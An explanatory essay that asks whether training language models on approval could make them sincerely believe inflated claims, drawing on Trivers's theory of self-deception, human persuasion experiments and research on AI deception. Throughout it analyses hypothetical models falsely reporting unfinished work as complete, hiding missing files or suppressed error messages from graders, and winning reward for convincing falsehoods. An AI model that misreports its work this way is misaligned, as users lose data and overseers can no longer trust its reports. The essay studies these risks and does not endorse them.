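# Self-deception that helps persuade others, as a prediction for AI models trained on approval

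## The hypothesis and the terms it needs

Self-deception, at its simplest, is a false belief that a person forms because of some motive or emotion and keeps despite contrary evidence. A common explanation is that such beliefs comfort the people who hold them. In 1976 the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers suggested that they also help people deceive others, because a speaker who believes a falsehood is more convincing than one who knows it is false. Developers train language models, the AI systems that write text and computer code, partly by rewarding outputs that people or other models approve of, and a false but convincing output can win approval. If Trivers's reasoning applies to these models, such training could produce a model that believes its own inflated claims, meaning statements that make an answer, a product or the model's own work look better than it is.

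Suppose a user asks a model to convert ten files of a program into another programming language. The model converts seven and reports that the task is complete. This report is false, but there are several possible explanations for it. The model may have registered that three files were unconverted and concealed this. It may have produced the sentence that usually pleases users at the end of a job, largely regardless of the state of the files. Or it may have treated the job as finished, in which case a method for detecting lies would not flag the report.

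### Trivers's theory

Trivers stated the idea in one sentence of his foreword to Richard Dawkins's book *The Selfish Gene*. He reasoned that if deceit is fundamental to animal communication, natural selection must favour animals that can spot it. That should in turn favour some self-deception among the deceivers, "rendering some facts and motives unconscious so as not to betray" what they are doing. The psychologist Steven Pinker suggested that Trivers's sentence might have the highest ratio of profundity to words in the history of the social sciences. Pinker's *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception* (2011) is a commentary on the full version of the theory, which Trivers had developed with the psychologist William von Hippel.

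Von Hippel and Trivers set out that full version in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011). They argued that a sincere deceiver has three advantages over a liar. The main one is that sincerity removes the tells, the signs that a speaker is knowingly lying. A used-car seller who believes the gearbox is sound has no guilty knowledge to give away. Sincerity also takes less mental effort, since a liar has to keep the true story in mind while telling the false one. And it reduces the punishment if the falsehood is discovered, because people tend to forgive an honest error more readily than a lie.

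The first two advantages overlap. Trivers's chapter *Deceit and Self-Deception* lists nervousness, signs of self-control and signs of mental effort as cues to lying between strangers, and ranks mental effort as apparently the most important. A speaker who no longer has to manage two stories therefore both saves the effort and hides the signs of it. This is an argument about what evolution should favour. Von Hippel later helped test it in an experiment, described in Scientific American, on people paid to present a man as good or bad.

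Von Hippel and Trivers also extended the theory from particular deceptions to overconfidence. People who overrate themselves show more confidence than the facts warrant, which brings them social advantages. Pinker accepted the argument about deceiving others but objected to extending it to cases where there is nobody else to fool, such as optimism that keeps a person motivated. He imagined a risky venture that has a 35% chance of success and is still worth attempting. A cautious mind that acts only when the chance exceeds 50% would attempt it if its estimate were inflated to 70% or its threshold were lowered to 30%. Pinker thought lowering the threshold was plainly better, because an inflated estimate would distort every other decision that relies on it. His objection has less force against models trained on approval than against motivational optimism, because these models always have an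 audience during training.

### How one mind can be deceiver and deceived

Ordinary deception takes two people, one who knows the truth and one who does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes two paradoxes that arise when one person is both deceiver and deceived. The static paradox concerns the resulting state of mind, since the self-deceiver would have to believe a claim and its negation at the same time. The dynamic paradox concerns the process, since a trick should fail on someone who knows it is a trick.

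Von Hippel and Trivers answered that the mind is not unified enough for these paradoxes to arise. Its processes can dissociate, or operate separately. Conscious memories and attitudes can dissociate from unconscious ones, and controlled processes from automatic ones. Accurate information can persist in one part of the mind while a false version in another part guides speech. Pinker argued that self-deception requires two representations of the same fact, one accurate and one systematically inaccurate, and that the part with the accurate one must control what the other part receives. On this view, a system with only a single, biased representation is wrong but not self-deceived, like a thermostat that reads too high.

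The encyclopedia also describes the philosopher Alfred Mele's less demanding account, in which a person can deceive herself by treating evidence in a biased way because of what she wants to be true. She need not intend to deceive herself or believe the truth deep down. A mother who wants her daughter to have no learning difficulties may misread the school reports and sincerely conclude that her daughter has none.

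Self-deception is less paradoxical in a language model than in a person, because training can produce the false belief that the model later states. The model need not have planned anything or know how it came by the belief. A workable definition of self-deception for models is a sincere false belief that exists because training rewarded holding it, not because the evidence favoured it. This is closer to Mele's view than to Pinker's. Pinker would call it self-deception only if the model also retained an accurate count of the files somewhere. Whether it does matters a good deal in practice, because an investigator might be able to find that count.

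### Approval training

Approval training rewards a model when a grader judges its output favourably, whether or not the judgement is correct. The grader can be a person or a model. Two well-known examples are reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the outputs, and constitutional AI, in which a model rates them against written principles.

In rough outline, the model writes one or more outputs in response to a request, and a grader scores them or picks the better one. The training system turns these judgements into a number, the reward, often using a second model trained to predict what graders will prefer. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour, to make outputs like those that earned high reward more likely. The cycle repeats many thousands of times. The facts affect the reward only through the grader's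 judgements, so approval can diverge from accuracy wherever the grader cannot or does not check.

Checking one more file can reverse which report training rewards, as some invented numbers for the ten files show. In this example, the grader gives 10 points for a report of completion that survives checking, 6 points for an honest report that seven files are done, and 0 points for a false report that the check exposes. If the grader opens one file at random, there is a 30% chance that it is one of the three unconverted files, so the false report earns 7 points on average and beats the honest one. If the grader opens two files, the chance that both are converted is 7/10 × 6/9, or about 47%, so the false report averages about 4.7 points and the honest one scores higher.

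In *AI Deception*, a survey of deceptive behaviour in AI systems, Park and colleagues (2023) suggested that ChatGPT and Claude still produced misleading outputs partly because approval training can favour plausible and convincing outputs over honest ones. They offered no experiment to isolate this effect. Their suggestion also explains only false claims, not false beliefs. A grader gives the same reward to a knowing lie and a sincere claim in the same words, so approval training can favour sincerity only if believing a claim changes what the model goes on to write or do.

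### What "belief" can mean for a model

People disagree about whether language models have beliefs. An investigator can set aside much of this disagreement by separating three things to look for.

The simplest is reported belief, which is the probability the model reports for a claim when someone asks about it separately. In the example, a person opens a fresh conversation, supplies the record of the work and asks how many files the model converted. Reports are easy to collect, but a model that lied once may lie again. Park and colleagues also discuss the view that language models play roles, with different prompts producing different characters. If that is right, the answer to a separate question may come from a different character than the one that wrote the original report.

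Actions can also be evidence of belief. Many philosophers, including Robert Stalnaker, whom Park and colleagues quote, hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. Suppose the next step of the job is to delete the ten original files. A model that aims to leave the user with a working program, and believes the conversion is complete, will delete all ten. Park and colleagues also count a model's text as behaviour, and regard it as meaningful evidence of belief when attributing beliefs and goals to the model explains that behaviour well. But an action reveals a belief only if one already knows the model's aim. A model indifferent to the user's program might delete the files whatever it believed.

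Other philosophers think belief requires more than a pattern of behaviour. For Jerry Fodor, beliefs are internal states that can be true or false and that cause what the system does. The nearest thing to evidence of such states in a language model comes from its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers train a probe, a simple classifier, to read from these activations whether the model represents a sentence as true. Critics have questioned the reliability of early probes. Finding that the activations carry some information also does not show that the model uses it.

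A model's reasoning, actions and private answers can disagree. It might answer that seven of ten files are done but still delete all ten originals. For Trivers's hypothesis, a sincere false belief is a false claim that the model treats as true when it reasons, acts and answers in private.

### Four things the model could be doing

In the table, asking "privately" means asking separately, in a setting where a pleasing answer is not rewarded. The action is deleting the originals, by a model whose goal is for the program to work.

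| What the model is doing | Its report | Asked privately | Must act on the claim | Activations read by a probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting honestly | Seven of ten files are done | Seven | Keeps the three originals it still needs | "Complete" registers as false, which matches the report |
| Lying knowingly | Complete | Seven, if it no longer gains by lying; otherwise it may repeat the lie | Keeps the three originals, unless that would expose the lie | "Complete" registers as false, which contradicts the report; there may be signs of deception too |
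| Speaking with indifference to truth | Complete | Seven, when the question directs it to the facts | Usually keeps the three originals | "Complete" registers as false, with little influence on the report |
| Believing the claim | Complete | Complete | Deletes all ten and loses three files | "Complete" registers as true, which matches the report |

These predictions are for clean cases, and real models may well be mixtures. Knowing lies and indifference to truth are the hardest to separate, because an accurate belief stays intact in both. They differ in whether that belief affects the claim. A liar says "complete" because the truth would not please, and has to know the truth to avoid it, while an indifferent speaker would have said "complete" anyway. So one could change what the model knows about its progress, keep everything else the same, and see whether its manner of reporting changes,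 for instance by becoming vaguer about particular files when some are missing.

The bottom row also requires distinguishing self-deception from simple error. A model that lost count believes its report as firmly as a self-deceived one, so all three measurements would come out the same. The two differ in how the false belief arose. If approval training produced it, the belief should be rarer in the same model before that training, and the errors should lean towards whatever graders like. A model that simply miscounts should sometimes report too little.

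### Lying, deception and the sincere inflated claim

Philosophers have no universally accepted definition of lying. The traditional one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), has four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement does not have to be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, thinking that he is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be there, but the prisoner has still lied, because he believed his statement was false. Someone who repeats a falsehood in good faith has not lied.

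By this standard, the model that conceals three missing files is lying, but the model that believes it converted them is not. The indifferent model is a borderline case. It has an accurate belief that contradicts its statement, but it is doubtful whether it intends anyone to believe anything. The philosopher Roy Sorensen's broader definition, on which lying is just asserting what one does not believe, would count the indifferent model as lying but not the sincere one.

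Park and colleagues say an AI system deceives when it systematically induces false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than saying what is true. They left the system's own beliefs out of the definition so that people could address the risk without first settling whether models have beliefs. A model that regularly reports unfinished work as complete, because such reports won approval in training, is therefore deceiving whether or not it believes the reports. A single mistaken report of completion would not count, because it is not systematic.

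This definition of deception is broad and somewhat strained. Park and colleagues also propose that, for reducing risk, the relevant question is whether the behaviour would count as deceptive in a human, and most people would hesitate to call a sincere but deluded coworker deceptive. But a user who deletes the originals because they trusted the model's report suffers the same harm whether or not the model believed it, which favours the broad definition when the concern is harm. Whether the model believes its claim does matter for detection. Park and colleagues call a model truthful when its outputs are true and honest when its outputs match its internal representations, so a model that believes its inflated claim is honest but untruthful.

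Such a claim therefore falls somewhere between a mistake and misalignment, where a system pursues something other than what its developers intended. As with a mistake, the model believes what it asserts. Better evidence would correct an ordinary mistake, but it may not correct this kind of claim for long if the training that produced the belief keeps rewarding it.

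## Experiments with people who had to persuade others

Trivers's theory requires both that wanting to persuade others changes what a speaker privately believes and that the changed belief makes the speaker more persuasive. Either could be true without the other. Advocates could end up with distorted beliefs that gain them nothing, and sincere speakers could be more persuasive even if needing to persuade did not make anyone more sincere.

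Testing either claim requires a measure of private belief, because someone who is trying to persuade others may also exaggerate to a researcher. In several of the experiments below, researchers therefore paid people for accurate answers that their audience never saw.

### How a motive to persuade changes beliefs

In *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017) gave people a persuasive task and measured how they processed information and how persuasive they were. According to Scientific American, 306 online participants wrote a speech about a fictional man named Mark, for a bonus that depended on how effective it was. Some had to present Mark as likable, some as unlikable, and the rest could convey whatever impression they formed. Before writing, they watched a series of short videos about him and could stop watching at any break. Some first saw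 Mark return a wallet and recycle, and later saw him punch a friend and catcall. Others saw the unpleasant videos first.

Participants who had to make Mark likable stopped watching sooner when the flattering videos came first. They also came to think better of him, and other participants found their speeches more convincing. Those who had to make him unlikable showed the reverse pattern.

This experiment is relevant to both claims, but its results could also have a more ordinary explanation. Participants may have stopped early because they already had enough material for the job they were paid to do. Having seen mostly kind acts, they would then think well of Mark if they forgot to allow for the videos they had skipped.

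*Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2019) reports an experiment in which 288 people took a short intelligence test in a Munich laboratory. Half then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing other participants, who acted as employers, that they had done well. The other half did not yet know about this. Everyone then privately estimated the chance that they ranked in the top two of their group of four.

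The payment rule made an honest estimate the best strategy. After a participant stated a probability, the computer drew another one at random. If the computer's number was higher, the participant received a lottery with that chance of winning €3. If it was lower, the participant won €3 only if they were actually in the top two. Suppose someone believes their chance of being in the top two is 50% but reports 62%, and the computer draws 55%. They then have what they believe is a 50% chance of winning, when an honest report would have given them a 55% chance.

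People who expected to persuade an employer put their chance of being in the top two at 62.0% on average, against 57.8% for the others. Exactly half of the participants can be in the top two, so both groups overrated themselves, and expecting to persuade someone added about four points to an excess of about eight. The difference between the groups only just reached the conventional threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049), and it misses that threshold if one removes a single participant from the uninformed group who reported a 5% chance. But Schwardmann and van der Weele repeated the comparison with 400 more people and found a larger gap, 60.8% against 54.4%. In the two samples combined, the difference is about six points and unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

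Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Strategically delusional*, studied written persuasion. In their main study, online workers answered 30 general-knowledge questions. Half then wrote an essay to convince five reviewers that they had scored well, and afterward estimated their own score, with a bonus for accuracy. The other half made the estimate first, before they knew there would be an essay. Soldà and colleagues reasoned that people who had been bluffing in their essays would stop exaggerating once they were paid for accuracy. But the essay writers estimated about 0.65 more correct answers than the others did, although the two groups had performed about equally well. In one version of the experiment, participants could choose ten of their answers to check, and those with an essay to write tended to choose in a way that gave them more favorable feedback. A smaller set of laboratory conditions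 supported the same conclusions.

This design also tests both claims, but its test of the effect of motives has a weakness. The essay writers estimated their scores after arguing their case, so their beliefs may have shifted because they wanted to persuade, or because writing the essay reminded them of the questions they had found easy.

Debating competitions allow a cleaner comparison, because debaters can report their beliefs after learning their side but before speaking. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. Organisers randomly assign each team to argue for or against a motion, and teams have 15 minutes to prepare. Debaters know the assignment is random, so they have no reason to treat it as evidence of which side is right.

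One motion was to regret the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement. Just before the debate, debaters estimated the probability that a factual claim favoring one side was true, for example that more than 35% of UK citizens in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for the UK in the Schengen Area. They also estimated the probability that the side supporting the motion would win at least half of the parallel debates in other rooms. Finally, they divided some money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

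Debaters also had an incentive to be accurate. If a debater reported a probability r that a statement was true, the chance of winning a prize was 1 − (R − r)², where R is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A debater who thinks a statement is as likely to be true as false has a 75% chance of winning by reporting 50%. Reporting 70% instead gives a 91% chance if the statement is true and a 51% chance if it is false, for an average of 71%.

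Before debaters knew their side, future supporters and opponents of the motions held the same factual beliefs on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, their beliefs differed by about 7 percentage points, with each group leaning towards the facts that suited its side. Their confidence in the side supporting the motion differed by about 6 points. The donations showed no clear effect until after the debate.

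After an hour of hearing the other side, debaters could list more opposing arguments (3.5 on average, up from 2.8), but the gap in factual beliefs only narrowed to about 5 points, and the gap in confidence did not narrow. The next day, the shift in factual beliefs was still about 80% of its size after the debate. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference, which counts against the idea that debaters were knowingly misreporting their beliefs. More experienced debaters shifted about half as much in their factual beliefs, but no less in their confidence. The adjudicators, who were experienced debaters themselves, predicted the shift and somewhat overestimated it for factual beliefs, so people in a community that knows about this bias can still have it.

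The table puts the shifts on a common scale by dividing each by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

| Study | People | Private belief | Shift towards the persuasive claim | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwardmann and van der Weele, both samples | 688 | Chance of ranking in the top two of four | About 6 percentage points | 0.31 |
| Soldà and colleagues, online sample | 600 | Number of correct answers | 0.65 of an answer | 0.11 |
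| Schwardmann and colleagues, debaters | 473 | Chance that a convenient fact is true | About 7 percentage points | 0.26 |

These effects are modest. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.31 means the average person who expected to persuade was more confident than about 62% of the comparison group.

Earlier laboratory studies reported much larger effects. Schwardmann and colleagues compared their debaters with seven of these studies, which had an average effect of 0.87 standard deviations. The debaters' average across all three measures was about a fifth of that. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that journals may favour striking results and that laboratory researchers may pick unusually polarising topics. The laboratory average also combines different kinds of experiments, including ones on bargaining and financial advice, some of which did not pay participants for accurate beliefs.

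In 1995 Linda Babcock and colleagues tested whether learning one's side in a fictitious lawsuit before reading the case materials widened disagreement about a fair settlement and about the judge's likely decision. They found effects of 1.09 and 0.93 standard deviations. Svenja Hippel and Sven Hoeppner repeated the experiment in 2019, in what may be the only exact replication in this literature, and found effects of 0.65 and 0.39, roughly half the original size. It would be reasonable to reduce other early estimates by a similar proportion.

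In a 2011 commentary on von Hippel and Trivers's theory, two psychologists argued that if self-deception serves to escape detection, people should deceive themselves more when the listener is more likely to catch them. They expected high-status listeners to be better at catching deception, because these listeners have more to lose and better access to accurate information. They reported that low-status participants unconsciously withheld information from themselves when they had a motive to deceive someone of high status, but not when the target was their equal. They published a study of this comparison in the journal *Evolutionary Psychology* in 2014.

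The comparison tests whether motives change what people can consciously report. It is a useful addition because people have a reason to deceive in both conditions and only the listener differs, so a bias towards the claim they have to defend would not explain the result. However, anxiety might explain it, since a high-status listener could make people anxious and anxiety can interfere with memory.

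### Whether sincere speakers are more persuasive

Confident people might persuade others because they are also more charming, better looking or more able. To measure the effect of belief itself, an experiment therefore has to change people's confidence without changing anything else about them.

Schwardmann and van der Weele varied contestants' confidence with a virtual draw of coloured balls. Each contestant saw one ball before meeting the employers. For contestants who ranked in the top two, the computer drew from an urn in which 15 of the 20 balls were black. For the rest, only 5 of the 20 were black. A black ball was therefore evidence of a top-two rank, but the colour was misleading a quarter of the time. Two contestants with the same rank could see different colours by luck and go into the meetings with different levels of confidence.

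In each meeting, an employer sat down in front of the contestant, who spoke only one sentence, stating his or her probability of being in the top two. The employer then gave his or her own estimate of that probability and could earn money by judging well. Among contestants of equal rank, those who had seen a black ball received estimates 5.7 points higher on a 100-point scale. Schwardmann and van der Weele calculated that each additional point of private confidence raised the employer's estimate by 0.32 points, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.57.

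Some of this could happen because confident people state higher numbers. A liar can do that too, so sincere belief would give no advantage there. But when the analysis held the stated number constant, each extra point of private confidence still went with a rating from employers that was 0.29 points higher. Employers apparently picked up something from the contestants' faces, voices or manner, as Trivers's theory requires.

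Combining the two stages gives a rough estimate of how much self-deception helps. The prospect of persuading raised private confidence by about 6 points, and each point of confidence raised an employer's estimate by 0.32 points, so self-deception would improve the estimate by about 2 points out of 100. That might decide a close contest but would rarely be enough for a weak candidate to win. The calculation assumes that confidence is equally persuasive whether it comes from a motive or from good news. The experiment did not test this, because the extra confidence in the meetings came from the ball.

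The two writing experiments did test whether motivated beliefs made people more persuasive. Soldà and colleagues found that the confidence people gained through motivated reasoning made them more persuasive, and Smith and colleagues reported the same sequence for the speeches about Mark. Writing is also the closer comparison for language models, which mostly communicate in text. But readers cannot see signs of nervousness such as fidgeting, and a writer with a biased sample of evidence has better material. Someone who has watched mostly flattering videos can describe Mark's good deeds, and someone who has checked ten easy answers can mention how many were right. Their texts might be more convincing even if their beliefs had no effect.

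The debating competitions provide only weak evidence that self-deception helps people persuade others. Debaters whose beliefs fit their assigned side received slightly higher speaker scores, but the relationship was only marginally significant (p < 0.10), and Schwardmann and colleagues treat it as indicative. It also appeared for beliefs that debaters held before they knew the motion. That is an advantage of arguing for something one already believes, which doesn't require self-persuasion.

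### Objections to the theory

If people are poor at detecting lies, liars have little need to deceive themselves. Laboratory studies generally find that people detect lies only slightly better than chance. Schwardmann and van der Weele reply that such studies may understate people's ability in ordinary life, where the targets of deception are spouses, recruiters and loan officers. Poor detection could also result from a long contest in which deceivers became good at hiding the signs of lying.

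Schwardmann and van der Weele gave some employers a three-minute lesson in spotting liars, expecting them to respond more to a contestant's private confidence. Very few contestants in these sessions happened to receive misleading feedback, which made it hard to separate confidence from real performance. Taken at face value, the results go against the prediction, since trained employers responded to contestants' actual rank and not to their confidence. But the researchers consider the data too difficult to interpret, so the dispute over lie detection remains open.

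People may also fear detection more than they need to. In an experiment at the University of California, San Diego, students recorded one true and one false video about a news event and earned money if viewers believed them. They expected viewers to believe the true videos 67% of the time and the false ones 51% of the time, but these expectations were inaccurate. A speaker who overestimates how well the audience detects lies may still want to believe a claim before making it. This could help explain what people do today, but it supports the evolutionary argument less, because natural selection would respond to how often listeners actually caught liars.

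Another objection is that self-deception may help people even without an audience, by making them feel better or keeping them motivated. Random assignment partly answers this objection. Everyone in the Munich experiment could feel better by thinking highly of themselves, but those who expected to meet employers were more overconfident than the rest. They may still have been so because they enjoyed looking forward to the €15. In their follow-up experiment, Schwardmann and van der Weele looked for this motive, as well as a wish to feel less guilty about lying and a wish to appear consistent to the experimenter. They found no evidence for any of the three, and some suggestive evidence for a motive to persuade.

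Von Hippel and colleagues compared the rival explanations by following 894 Australian schoolboys for two years. Scientific American reported that boys who overrated their athletic ability became more popular over time. Overconfidence about sport or intelligence predicted neither better mental health nor better performance. These results only partly favour a social benefit over a private one, because overconfidence about intelligence did not predict popularity either. The researchers suggested that intelligence may have mattered less than sport among teenage boys, which is plausible, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result.

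The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier raised a different concern, telling Scientific American that overconfidence may backfire in the long run. The result for the schoolboys is some evidence against this, as is work by the psychologist Cameron Anderson, who found that others see overconfident people as more competent and give them higher status. But neither finding shows what happens after an audience discovers a specific exaggeration. In the Munich experiment, employers made their judgements and left, so contestants risked no later punishment. The result might be quite different for a salesperson who depends on repeat customers.

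Self-deceivers also risk losing information they need. The two psychologists who studied high-status listeners answered that self-deception could be temporary, with people losing access to the truth while they deceive others and regaining it afterward. The debaters do not fit this account well, because most of the shift in their factual beliefs was still there the next day, after they had taken part in at least one unrelated debate.

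The most serious objection is that a biased belief need not be self-deception. Mercier called the concept misleading because it suggests that one part of a person deliberately fools another. He and Dan Sperber have proposed that human reasoning developed to produce arguments that persuade others. On their account, people look for arguments that support their own side, find plenty, and don't allow for how one-sided the search was. The false belief is then a by-product of preparing to argue, and the speaker need not gain anything from holding it.

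The debating data partly support this account. Debaters listed almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. This imbalance statistically accounted for 44% of the shift in their confidence, but only 14% of the shift in their factual beliefs. Schwardmann and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the rest of these shifts served a purpose. Debaters' failure to correct for a one-sided search for arguments could also be motivated, since they have little reason to look for flaws in a convenient conclusion.

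Zhang and Rand (2024), in *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. One group earns money for writing messages that persuade others to support or oppose a social issue. Another earns money for summarising the arguments on one side. Both groups have to think about one-sided material, but only the first has to persuade anyone. Handling the arguments is enough to explain the effect if both groups' beliefs shift equally, but the need to persuade must contribute something if the persuaders' beliefs shift more.

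Zhang and Rand describe the self-deception explanation as popular but empirically untested. This may sound too strong after the experiments above, but evidence that motives shift beliefs and that beliefs help persuasion does not establish that beliefs shift *because* this helps persuasion. The definition of self-deception used for models here requires that causal link, since a false belief must exist because holding it was rewarded.

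Wehofsits (2023) argues in *The relationship between self-deception and other-deception* that it is hard to say without contradiction that self-deception helps people deceive others. Less demanding accounts of self-deception, such as Mele's, avoid the original paradoxes of self-deception but in her view do not remove this one. A car seller who sincerely believes the gearbox is sound is no longer lying to buyers about it, so it is odd to say that the seller holds this belief in order to deceive them. An evolutionary account can avoid some of this oddity because it explains the self-deception by selection over many generations, not by the seller's intention to deceive.

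### From a change of belief to an evolved capacity

None of these experiments can establish that evolutionary history. The Munich sessions lasted slightly over an hour, and the debaters' beliefs shifted within 15 minutes of learning their side. Such results show how people respond to a persuasive task now. The capacity behind them could have evolved because it helped people persuade, but it could also be a habit that people learn during their lives after noticing that their sincere pitches succeed. The results would also look much the same under Mercier and Sperber's by-product explanation.

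Mathematical models show that the evolutionary story is possible. Soldà and colleagues cite work by Aviad Heifetz and others, who found that evolution need not favour accurate beliefs when a person's beliefs affect how others perceive them. Showing that this happened in humans would require evidence that self-deception gave people a reproductive advantage by making them more persuasive, or that it has features only this function would explain. One such feature would be that people deceive themselves more when their listeners are better at catching lies, if this effect proved reliable and anxiety could not explain it.

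## When approval training would favour sincere belief over lying

It is easier to study why self-deception might arise in language models than why it spread in humans. Developers choose what training rewards and can compare a model before and after training, but nobody can rerun human evolution. Researchers can therefore ask which rewards would favour a model that believes its inflated claims over one that lies.

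### Four conditions

Trivers's argument carries over to approval training only if four things are true:

- Inflated claims win more approval than honest ones, at least some of the time.
- Tells sometimes expose knowing lies, and graders then give less reward.
- Training can change what the model believes as well as what it claims.
- Acting on the false belief costs the model little reward elsewhere.

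If inflated claims win no extra approval, the model gains nothing by lying or by deceiving itself. If nothing gives a lie away, a liar wins as much approval as a believer and still has an accurate picture of the world to use in other tasks. If training changes what the model says but not what it believes, it produces a model that lies or doesn't care whether its claims are true. And if the false belief causes failures that graders notice, training will tend to correct it.

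Training strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded output, including any beliefs it relied on. Suppose a model converts seven of ten files but reports that it converted all ten, and the grader approves. If the model wrote this because it had represented the job as complete, the reward makes it more likely to represent similar jobs as complete. If it had registered the three missing files, the reward makes it more likely to knowingly give false reports. Which tendency grows depends on how often each occurs and how much reward each earns.

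### A small model of the rewards

Some invented numbers illustrate how the conditions interact. Suppose a grader gives 0.8 for an inflated claim that it accepts, 0.5 for an honest, more modest report, and −0.2 for a lie that it exposes. If a tell exposes the lie with probability t, lying earns an average of 0.8 × (1 − t) − 0.2 × t = 0.8 − t. A model that believes the claim has no tell, but its false belief lowers its reward on other tasks by c, so its net reward is 0.8 − c.

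The grader could also check the claim itself, for instance by opening the converted files. Suppose this check exposes a false claim with probability q = 0.4, whether or not the model believes it. A sincere model then earns 0.8 − q − c. The table uses c = 0.1 throughout and assumes that tells and checks work independently.

| Chance that a tell exposes a lie (t) | Honest report | Knowing lie | Sincere false belief | Knowing lie, with claims checked | Sincere false belief, with claims checked |
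|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

If the claim isn't checked and there are no tells, lying scores highest. Lying and sincere belief tie when t equals c, and sincere belief scores higher when t is larger. In the bottom row, a developer who looks only for lies has made lying a bad strategy, but the model still scores higher by believing an inflated claim than by reporting honestly. Checking the claim penalises both lying and sincere error, and honesty then scores highest in every row.

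The check doesn't have to be very good. With these numbers, honesty beats sincere false belief when q is above 0.2, and honesty beats lying without tells when q is above 0.3.

However, this result depends on the assumption that the grader punishes a sincere falsehood as heavily as a lie. Von Hippel and Trivers argued that people forgive honest mistakes more readily, and a grader with a lie detector might do the same. If the grader gave more than 0.3 for an honest mistake it caught, sincere false belief would again earn more than honest reporting, even with a 40% chance of being caught. So combining claim checks with leniency towards models that appear sincere could be risky.

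The table also leaves out indifference to truth, which could do better than either lying or sincerity. An indifferent speaker keeps an accurate belief for other tasks and so avoids most of c. If tells come from the effort of concealing the truth, it may avoid those too, and would earn close to 0.8 wherever nobody checks the claim. Sincerity would beat indifference only if the grader could detect a mismatch between the model's claims and its beliefs even when the model isn't trying to hide anything.

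*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) distinguishes conditioned from tactical deception, using a framework that Mitchell and Thompson developed for animals in 1986. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then play in the garden. Its owner now has a false belief, but the dog may simply have learned that whining gets the door open, which would make the deception conditioned. In tactical deception, the deceiver acts in order to change what someone believes. The paper focuses on detecting tactical deception, and a detector that found nothing else would leave a model free to repeat pleasing claims out of habit. If such a detector were part of the reward, training would probably favour indifference to the truth over sincere belief, since becoming indifferent is a smaller change than forming a new belief.

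### When graders see only part of the work

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) give a mathematical argument in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that approval training rewards inflated results when graders cannot see everything. They analysed reinforcement learning from human feedback in which a person compares two attempts at a task and tends to prefer the one that seems more valuable. The person sees only some of what happened, such as a log file, and has to guess the rest. Standard training treats the person's choices as if they were based on everything that happened, so with unlimited data it learns to reward how valuable an attempt looks rather than how valuable it is.

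Lang and colleagues write the apparent value of an attempt as G_obs and its true value as G. The overestimation error is G_obs − G if the attempt looks better than it is, and zero otherwise. The underestimation error is G − G_obs if the attempt looks worse than it is, and zero otherwise. They then compare the policy (way of choosing actions) that training favours with the truly best policy.

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average overestimation error than the best policy and looks better to the grader. It shows *overjustification* if it reduces the grader's underestimation but does less valuable work. Scott Emmons, one of the paper's authors, illustrated both with his childhood chores in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. Sweeping dirt under the couch made the house look cleaner than it was, which is inflation. Taking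 a longer route through the living room with a broom, so that his parents would see him working, is overjustification.

The main theorem covers cases where the state of the world fully determines what the grader sees. Lang and colleagues proved that in these cases, if no policy both looks best to the grader and is truly best, the policy that training favours must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

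Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best policy does work worth 7 points that looks worth 6, while the trained policy does work worth 5 that looks worth 9. Apparent value minus true value is −1 for the best policy and 4 for the trained one. This difference always equals average overestimation minus average underestimation, so it can rise only if overestimation increases or underestimation decreases. Because the trained policy also looks better and does less valuable work than the best one, an increase in overestimation counts as deceptive inflation, and a decrease in underestimation counts as overjustification.

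Lang and colleagues also simulated a system that installs software and can suppress error messages in the log a person reads. If a package is missing from the log, the person may think that the system never tried to install it, or that the installation failed and the system hid the error. Unless the person is suspicious enough, training favours hiding errors. In one simulation, where the person considered the two explanations equally likely, the trained system hid its errors and the person overestimated its results by an average of 1.5 points of reward.

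Giving the training process an accurate model of what the person saw and believed led to the best policy in three of four test cases. The exception was the case where the system could suppress installation errors. A successful installation looks the same to the person whether or not the system suppressed errors, so the person's choices don't contain enough information for training to penalise the suppression.

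Inflation also depends on the grader not knowing how the system behaves. If the grader knew the system's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, apparent and true value would match on average. A grader who learned how often "complete" meant "seven out of ten" could discount the claim.

The definition of deceptive inflation refers to the grader's error and the apparent reward, but not to what the system believes. Emmons told Filan that he and his co-authors had deliberately made it "agnostic to the agent's internal mental processes". A system could meet the definition by learning through trial and error that certain actions win approval. Emmons's example was a robot that opens a refrigerator door, after which a person somehow concludes that it has cleaned the whole house. Training would favour this behaviour only if the mistaken conclusion won the robot more approval.

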